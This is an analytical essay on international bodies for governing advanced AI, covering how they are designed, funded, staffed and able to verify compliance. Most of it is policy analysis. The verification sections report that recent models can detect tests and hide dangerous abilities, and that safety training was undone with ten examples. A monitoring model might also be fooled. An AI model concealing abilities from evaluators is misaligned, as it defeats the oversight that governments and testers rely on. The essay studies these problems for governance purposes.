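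WAICO's mandate is limited to AI but broad within that field, covering training, technical standards, open-source software and matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. It does not appear to include checking anyone's conduct. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and reports that joining will not unnecessarily restrict a country's AI development.

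Many governments have good reason to want what WAICO offers, because they lack the chips, data and specialists to build advanced models, and a foreign supplier can cut them off. In June 2026 the United States briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. China's open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, are cheaper and harder to withdraw. But China may restrict its technology too. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites reports that Chinese agencies had discussed with leading companies whether foreigners should be able to download their models.

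Alongside WAICO's launch, China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. It plans to provide them through centres linked to groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, so counting all the places as WAICO's output would credit the organization with work that China could have done without it.

On 6 November 2026 China's legislature ratified the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to do so. Three days later its foreign ministry said it was still working to get the organization running.

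### The testing network and the Council of Europe convention

In 2024, the institutes that test advanced AI for governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, which was not a founding member, has its own counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. When the association started in 2025, it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear equipped to test advanced models itself.

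The network has no founding treaty, and its members cooperate by agreement. Each government pays for its own institute, and Britain coordinates the joint work. Between November 2024 and July 2025 the institutes ran three joint testing exercises, first on an openly available model and later on AI agents. Such exercises can reveal when two institutes get different results because they ran the same test differently. Any future agreement that sets a safety threshold would need this work, because a threshold is of little use if the same model passes in one country and fails in another.

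Membership in the network gives an institute no right to access a company's unreleased models. The British and American institutes have obtained early access through voluntary agreements with companies. The EU has more power, since its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and fine them. But that power comes from European law, so other members of the network cannot use it.

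The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, took the more traditional route of a treaty. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, as did Georgia, which later joined WAICO. Canada and Japan signed later. China did not take part in the negotiations.

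The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Its obligations fall on states, which must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. Like most human rights treaties, it relies on self-reporting for monitoring. Each state can choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or to deal with the risks they create in another way. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

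The table compares the five bodies on the features examined in earlier sections.

| Body | Mandate | Who decides | Staff and money | Power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Reports on non-military AI | The 40 experts | UN staff, within existing resources | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion of non-military AI | No votes; two chairs write a summary | UN staff, within existing resources | None |
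| WAICO | Training, standards and industrial cooperation | A Council of member states; voting rule unclear | A Secretariat in Shanghai; size and funding unclear | None announced |
| Testing network | Methods for testing advanced AI | The institutes, by agreement | Each government funds its own institute | Can test only models that its members can obtain |
| Council of Europe convention | AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of the parties | Council of Europe staff; parties from outside the Council also contribute | Reviews states' own reports |

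Governments largely deal with military AI separately. At a UN arms conference on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

### The call from Bridgetown

Two days later Guterres asked for much more than any of these bodies provides. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which is far easier to do.

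Guterres wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so countries could learn from one another. "Independent oversight" could mean inspectors with their own instruments or a committee that reads companies' reports. The history of nuclear and human rights monitoring suggests the two would achieve very different things.

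More than 250 delegates from governments, technology companies, safety institutes and other groups attended the summit, according to Tan (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The summit's statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share.

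Barbados, the co-host, wanted protection that a small country could use by itself. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said governments should be able to shut off a company's models in an emergency, and that buyers should make this a condition of sale. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. Macron's proposal could pressure companies if large markets adopted it, much as the threat of American port rules pressured tanker owners.

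AFP's report contains no reply from the United States, China or the EU. AFP calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while Washington and Beijing compete for the lead. The two governments' earlier conduct supports this pessimism. The United States voted against the Panel's members and argued against heavy regulation in July. In September President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. China is more welcoming to international bodies, but the one it founded promises not to constrain its members unnecessarily.

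In July, the American and Chinese governments were preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development, although the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. But Stokel-Walker quotes Oweke's complaint that companies asked governments to act together and then "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI.

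A year is very little time for an agreement of this kind. UN members agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024 and received its preliminary report in July 2026:

11 months to pass the founding resolution + 6 to appoint the experts + 5 to publish = 22 months

That was for a panel with no binding powers. China took about 12 months to go from proposing WAICO to a signed text, but it negotiated mostly with friendly governments and asked them to give up very little. A framework with independent oversight would need the consent of the governments that host the leading companies, and those governments have the most to lose from it.

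Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will not be there to press for his proposal. Governments had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. The Dialogue in May 2027, about halfway to his deadline, is an obvious place for them to take up the proposal.

### Too young to judge

Gray's test of vitality needs a recent past for comparison, and most of these bodies hardly have one.

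| Body | Meetings | Output | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Began meeting in 2026 | A preliminary report and two briefs by November 2026 | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | One session, in July 2026 | Discussion, and initiatives from the Secretary-General | None |
| WAICO | Signing ceremony in July 2026 | A founding agreement | None |
| Testing network | Since November 2024 | Three joint testing exercises by July 2025 | Short |
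| Council of Europe convention | Its conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force | The treaty itself | None |

The Panel's second brief, published the day before the Bridgetown summit, covered countries' capacity to use and test AI. allAfrica reports that the brief stressed the value of testing AI systems in local languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them.

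Under Gray's labels, the Panel and the Dialogue would both count as alive today, because any activity is an increase from none. The short-term index that Sommerer and colleagues used needs three earlier years of output, so a body that started work in 2026 could first be scored for 2029. Even then, the count could mislead. If the Panel publishes one preliminary report and two briefs in its first year, then one full report and one brief in its second, its output falls from three documents to two, though the full report may be worth more than all the first year's documents together.

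The testing network has the longest record, but it is still too short to distinguish a trend from chance scheduling. The number of exercises also doesn't show whether they led any company to fix a fault or any government to change a rule. Even if a company did fix a fault, testing by a single institute might have been enough to prompt it.

These bodies lack powers by design, so they are failing only if they do their limited jobs badly. The Panel would be failing if it missed its annual reports or if experts in the field stopped trusting them, but not because OpenAI can refuse to give it records. The Dialogue, which has no power to make rules, would be in trouble if far fewer than 163 delegations came to New York, or if the large AI powers sent only junior officials.

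A reasonable early test of WAICO is whether the Council meets and the Secretariat hires staff once enough members have ratified. A later test is whether members other than China propose programmes and get them adopted. If WAICO held yearly meetings in Shanghai while China ran all the training through its own agencies, it could look active without adding anything. Slow ratification in its first few months would be much weaker evidence of failure, since governments often take years to bring a treaty into force.

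A weak design can still be evidence of what the founders wanted. Governments could have given the Panel a right to request information from companies, or written a duty to report incidents into WAICO's agreement. Some may have accepted weak bodies because too few countries would join stronger ones, hoping to strengthen them later. Others may have preferred bodies that would not interfere with them. The UN review in 2027 or 2028 will help separate the two groups, because governments that want a stronger body will then have to propose specific powers and pay for the staff to use them.

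## What a body overseeing advanced AI would need, and what would leave it ignored

Researchers, company heads and some governments have proposed international bodies with far more power over AI than any that exists. The record of other organizations can help us choose between these designs, but much of it comes from food aid, shipping and nuclear fuel, and some of the findings apply poorly to AI.

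### The main designs

The best-known design copies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes a version by the researcher Haydn Belfield, in which an International AI Agency would work alongside an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, national rules based on how much computing power a company uses, and an American-led partnership to develop advanced AI.

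*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the inspection of companies to governments. An international body would certify each country whose rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods whose production used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal draws on the Financial Action Task Force and the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation.

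*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) divides the work among four possible bodies. One would report on the science, one would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one would give more countries access to advanced AI, and one would bring researchers together to work on safety. One reason to separate inspection from the distribution of benefits is that staff working on the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking came under pressure to please governments that were also the Bank's clients.

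The most demanding design is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A technical body would check how members used their AI chips. If it could not tell whether an owner was using chips for banned training, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. A state under suspicion would therefore lose the use of its chips when the evidence was unclear, whereas under most inspection treaties uncertainty helps that state.

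Speakers at the UN Security Council offered more modest ideas on 23 September 2026, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for verifying those agreements. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies share full records of what their AI agents do. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

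| Design | Whom the body checks | What follows a failure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agency model | Governments and their data centres | A report to members or the Security Council | The United States and China have vetoes there |
| Certification | National regulators | Loss of trade in AI goods and chips | Hard to use against the largest suppliers |
| Four separate bodies | Varies; only one might monitor | Depends on the body | Harder to trade benefits for inspections |
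| Draft treaty of 2025 | Owners of AI chips, and researchers | Owners switch off their chips | Asks most of the countries that lead in AI |
| Security Council proposals | Mainly companies' models and incidents | Mostly left open | Easy to agree to without changing much |

Governments disagree about whether to build any of these. At the Council meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international talks on AI must not become a step towards governing it globally, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had rejected centralized international control just as firmly a year earlier, the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. France called for common rules within the UN, while Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, Tan reports.

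China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, also sets out a plan for a UN-centred system. But support for the UN's role may not extend to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Speeches at the General Assembly commit governments to very little, though AI came up in 128 of the 194 given in September, up from five speeches four years earlier.

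### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes fast.

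Hatz replies that an analogy between nuclear technology and AI can be useful even if the match isn't close. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps them identify nuclear policies that probably won't work for AI because the technologies differ.

The case for studying nuclear history is good, but the case for copying the IAEA is weaker. Nuclear inspectors can look for a missing 25 kg of uranium-235. A trained AI model is a file that people can copy, and nobody can recall it once users have downloaded it. Small changes can also make a model more dangerous. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA could monitor the data centres that train the largest models,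 but it would have little control over what people did with the models afterwards.

The politics of nuclear control may apply to AI better than the technology does. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organization would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In one account that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China would have similar reasons to refuse an AI agreement that locked in an American lead.

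### A short list of tasks that can change

Organizations with a few measurable tasks can more easily show whether they are succeeding, although researchers have not established that a narrow mandate makes them perform better. An AI body could keep a register of large data centres and their chips, run agreed tests on the most capable models, and collect reports of serious incidents. Outsiders could check this work, for instance by looking for known data centres missing from the register. But a complete register would not make any model safer, so reviewers should also check whether companies fixed the faults found in testing.

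A fixed list of tasks and limits would soon go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Officials can revise this figure, but the Act has no formula for doing so automatically. Ansari notes that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for three years:

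growth in training computing power = 2^6 = 64 times

A limit on computing power that covered only the leading models at the start would later cover many ordinary ones. Better training methods can also let dangerous models fall below the limit, because developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. The body would therefore need to be able to raise or lower its limits.

A body overseeing advanced AI could use a procedure from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. Amendments to many of the agency's technical rules take effect on a set date unless enough members object, so a government cannot delay them by doing nothing. This fits the evidence that organizations make more decisions in the long run when no member holds a veto. Setting a date to review each of the body's tasks would also help, because the UN rarely ends old tasks.

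Countries without large AI companies may want something in return for joining, as many did when they gave up nuclear weapons. Access to computing power would be an obvious offer. Ho and colleagues' design would have a separate body provide it, which would keep the inspectors from being distracted but make it harder for governments to negotiate inspections and access together.

### Staff who understand the models

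Lall found that donors gave better ratings to organizations whose staff controlled the agenda in practice, regardless of the founding rules. His data included neither of the main weapons inspectorates, so the finding transfers more easily to a body that trains officials or funds research than to one that conducts inspections. He argues that technical work protects staff from interference because delegates cannot easily second-guess it. That would protect an AI body's staff from most governments, but less from the United States and China, which have plenty of AI specialists of their own and the most power to interfere.

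A body overseeing advanced AI would have few qualified people to recruit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI. If there are 10,000, a body that wanted 200 would have to hire 2% of the field. Companies pay these researchers far more than the UN does, so a body on the ordinary UN pay scale would probably have to rely on junior staff or on experts borrowed from companies and governments.

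Borrowed experts may have divided loyalties. The UN Special Commission in Iraq borrowed many of its inspectors, and the United States used it as cover for spying. An engineer on loan from an AI company could learn a rival's secrets or go easy on a future employer. The body could forbid inspectors from joining a company they had recently inspected, but it would then need to pay them even more.

Gray's study of headquarters cities suggests putting the office where specialists already want to live. For a body overseeing AI, that could mean the San Francisco area, but the US government could then refuse visas to Chinese inspectors. Several offices in different countries would cost more but give any one host government less control.

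AI could do some of the inspection. Scher suggests software that screens a company's code and reports only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. This would also save staff time. But the best model for the job might come from one of the companies under inspection, and a developer might find ways to fool it.

### Money that one country cannot withdraw

Dues prevent any one payer from directing how staff spend its contribution, but the American exit from the World Health Organization (WHO) showed that they don't stop a large payer from leaving. A fee on computing power might seem better, because income would grow with the industry. But most of the industry is in two countries. Gomes cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and China about 15%. For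 a body with a budget of $200 million:

American share from a fee on computing power = 0.75 × 200 = $150 million

American share at the rate of its WHO dues = 0.22 × 200 = $44 million

The fee would make an American withdrawal more than three times as damaging. The body would need a $300 million reserve, more than its annual budget, to replace the lost income for two years.

Collecting the fee when chips leave the factory would make it harder to avoid. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). But China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a treaty that gave Taiwan's government a formal role would be very hard to negotiate with Beijing.

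If companies pay, staff may also start to treat them as customers. American nuclear regulation partly addresses this risk. Plant operators cover most of the regulator's budget, but they are required by law to pay, cannot choose their inspectors and cannot stop paying after a bad report. An international body could copy this only if governments collected the money for it. Dues with a low cap on each member's share look safer as the main source of income, with company fees going into a reserve.

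### What inspectors can count

Nuclear inspectors have caught states cheating when they could take their own measurements and look beyond declared material, but have missed cheating when they could only check a state's own accounts. Large data centres suit this kind of inspection because they need a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite software that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in one sample of satellite images, but missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

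The number of large sites is manageable. A 2023 estimate put it at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, including data centres that do no AI work. Two visits a year to each would mean:

2 × 335 = 670 visits, up to 2 × 1,325 = 2,650 visits

The IAEA already carries out around 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. There are probably more large data centres now than in 2023, but inspectors could start with those that hold many AI chips. Inspecting every data centre above 0.1 MW would be far harder, since there may be 10,000 to 30,000.

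Investigators could also use chip records to find hidden sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, they could fill 100 secret data centres of 10 MW each. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them.

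In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they studied need years of development. Ansari rated 20 hardware-based mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Checking what people do with the chips is much harder. Software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres that cooperate, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Research is harder still to monitor. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two well-known models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No inspector could find every group of eight chips. But many ideas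 that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers still need bigger sites to find out which are worth using.

A model's abilities and aims have no physical size to measure. Testers can give it tasks, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal data does not solve the problem. Suppose a test reveals a dangerous ability 90% of the time when a model behaves normally, but the model recognizes the test and hides the ability in half of all cases:

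chance of detection = 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%

In the earlier deterrence example, the gain from cheating was 10 and the penalty for getting caught was 20. The fall in the chance of detection from 90% to 45% would reduce the expected penalty from 18 to 9, which is less than the gain, so a company that knew about the ability would profit from concealing it.

| What the body wants to know | Possible methods | How well they work now |
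|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, power records, visits | Well, unless the owner hides the site |
| Where the small ones are | Sales records, informants | Poorly |
| Who has the chips | Factory records, counts on site | Well for new chips if factories cooperate |
| What the chips are doing | Power and network data, repeating declared work | Uncertain against a determined cheat |
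| What researchers are developing | Interviews, informants, code reviews | Poorly for small experiments |
| What a model can do | Tests with full access | Partly, since a model may hide an ability |
| What a model aims to do | Tests, study of its internal workings | No reliable method |

Equipment rules worked for oil tankers because a ship with the right tanks had little oily water to dump. But an AI company can register every chip and still train a dangerous model. Inspectors could use chip counts to decide where to look, but they would still need to examine what the chips are used for.

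They would also need tips, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq and Iran. Scher suggests rewarding informants, modelled on an American financial regulator's scheme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That regulator pays informants a share of the penalties it collects, so an AI body with no power to fine anyone would have to find the money elsewhere.

### Access that companies grant

Some AI companies already let outsiders examine their models. Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, and that no law requires developers to take part. Anthropic gave outside assessors access in October 2026, and OpenAI did so in November.

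These arrangements weaken the common objection to inspection that companies could never let outsiders near their secrets. They may also train people a public inspectorate could later hire. But the assessors depend on the companies' consent, unlike the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978, who have legal authority.

Iran twice accepted wider nuclear inspections voluntarily and twice stopped them during a dispute. An AI company that had let assessors in voluntarily would have most reason to end or narrow their access just when they had found something serious. Companies with less to hide may also be more willing to invite assessors in, so good reports on Anthropic and OpenAI would not be evidence about a company that had refused.

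### When the United States or China is at fault

Penalties deter a state only if someone is willing to impose them. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action, so an AI body that sent its findings there could not expect the Council to penalize either country.

Trade penalties would work better against small countries than against the United States or China. Under the certification design, members would have to give up American or Chinese AI, which many of them depend on. A few countries have more leverage because they control parts of the chip supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two of the three producers of the memory those chips need are South Korean. But South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, so they are very unlikely to withhold equipment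 from the United States. They might withhold it from China, where the Netherlands already restricts what ASML can sell.

That leaves the two powers to punish each other. Suppose both accept a limit on training, and breaking it would bring a gain of 10. Inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting a breach, after which the other side abandons the limit too, at a cost of 15 to the cheat:

expected cost = 0.80 × 15 = 12, so the limit holds

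If the cheat has gained such a head start by then that the other side's response costs it only 10:

expected cost = 0.80 × 10 = 8, so cheating pays

An inspectorate would support this kind of bargain by detecting breaches early, without imposing penalties itself. The pooled evidence on treaties is mildly encouraging, since trade agreements worked about as well without formal enforcement as with it, perhaps because members could retaliate directly. But retaliation may work less well for AI, because a country can quickly raise a tariff and lower it again but may never catch up with a rival's more powerful AI.

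In September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The agreement is narrow, but it starts with the two governments whose consent matters most. An international body could later give them a neutral way to check each other's claims.

### Companies as the regulated parties

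Treaties bind governments, but private companies build most advanced AI. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. A body that dealt only with diplomats could easily miss those decisions.

Governments still have powerful ways to control companies, as Chesterman accepts, because they regulate markets, infrastructure and the supply of chips. International rules have also reached private businesses. The tanker treaties changed what shipowners built, and chemical weapons inspectors visit private plants. The small number of leading AI companies may even help, since inspectors would have fewer sites and managers to deal with.

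Some AI companies say they want oversight. Altman told the Council that decisions about AI should not belong to San Francisco's labs alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio was less sympathetic and said the companies could slow down by themselves if they chose to. Governments would still need to act, because a voluntary slowdown would last only as long as every leading company kept to it. But a government that wants its companies to win the race will probably shield them from inspectors, which would make the dispute one between states again.

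### Development that outruns diplomacy

AI may change too quickly for any treaty to keep up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls time "the enemy of action". It discusses Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

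The timetables support this criticism. UN members took 22 months to get from agreeing on a scientific panel to receiving its preliminary report. At the rate of growth that Ansari describes, the computing power used in the largest training runs would have multiplied in that time by:

2^(22 ÷ 6) = 13

Ansari also cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that can securely record their own use, and four more years to put enough of them into service. The total is five and a half to eight years.

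Governments can move faster after a crisis, but they don't always. Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis, and gives the League of Nations, the UN and the IAEA as examples. He also mentions the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. But after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol.

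Preparation could save some of that time. Governments could agree on definitions, train inspectors and practise visits before they accept any limits. Scher and Thiergart find that physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology, so a treaty could begin with people and cameras. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* recommends that the General Assembly start work on verification before the next major leap in capability. Diplomacy would still be slower than AI development, but governments would have a workable text ready if they suddenly wanted one.

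### Three possible bodies compared

Suppose governments create three bodies in 2028, and the United States and China join all of them. An inspectorate can visit any data centre above 10 MW unless three quarters of its council votes to stop the visit. It has 300 staff and relies on dues. A scientific panel publishes a yearly report that governments do not edit. A forum meets once a year and takes no votes.

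In the table, high confidence means several kinds of evidence agree and transfer easily to AI. Medium means the evidence is good but comes from a rather different field, and low means the judgement is mostly inference.

| Body | Judgement for its first ten years | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | It survives | Medium | Organizations with at least 50 staff rarely close |
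| Inspectorate | It finds most large data centres that members fail to declare | Medium | Large sites are visible, but owners may hide them |
| Inspectorate | It reliably detects dangerous abilities in models | Low; probably not | Models can recognize tests |
| Inspectorate | It cannot by itself make the United States or China keep a limit | High | Nobody above them can impose a penalty |
| Panel | It keeps publishing reports that specialists use | Medium | Climate scientists have managed this for decades |
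| Panel | Its reports alone do not lead either power to restrict its companies | Medium | Governments have approved climate findings without acting on them |
| Forum | It keeps meeting | High | UN members rarely end what they have started |
| Forum | It produces no binding limits | Medium | It has no votes, though members could negotiate elsewhere |

The inspectorate could do the most good, but it depends on the least likely assumption, which is that the major AI powers would admit inspectors. The United States would probably not join one soon, given its position in September. If it stayed out, inspectors could not enter the country with most of the world's AI computing power, and China would have little reason to admit them either.

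The panel is the safer investment because it costs little, needs no right of entry and could develop the definitions that inspectors would later use. The forum is unlikely to change anyone's conduct directly, but it lets smaller countries be heard and would be a convenient place to start negotiations after a crisis. Neither can replace an inspectorate if a government or company is hiding something.

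### Warning signs

An AI body will probably be ignored if several of the following signs appear in its first years. One sign alone is weak evidence, since some useful organizations have shown at least one.

- The United States or China stays outside, or can block an inspection alone. The International Bauxite Association lost its hold on the market when Australia left, and Russia's veto ended the UN's joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria.
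- Delegates write the plans and the budget while staff take notes. The Food and Agriculture Organization works much like this and has far lower ratings than the World Food Programme, whose staff do the drafting.
- Senior technical posts stay empty, or the body fills them with people on loan. CARICOM's secretariat declined as it struggled to recruit, and borrowed inspectors damaged the UN's reputation for independence in Iraq.
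- One government or company provides so much money that its departure would stop the work. WHO had to cut its budget and staff after the United States left.
- Inspectors see only what companies and governments declare. Iraq passed regular nuclear inspections while it worked on a bomb at the same site.
- The body has strong powers that nobody uses. No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, and the IAEA has avoided special inspections since North Korea refused one.
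- The first serious finding has no consequences. The Security Council imposed no penalty on North Korea in 1993, and ten years later the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Every member complies from the first day at no cost. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued, this often means that the agreement asks for little that members were not already doing.
- Limits and tasks stay the same while the technology changes. Old tasks have piled up at the UN because most of its mandates set no date for review.
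- Annual reports count meetings and trainees but not changes in what companies do. USAID's trainers in South Africa kept careful attendance figures for sessions that seemed to have little effect.
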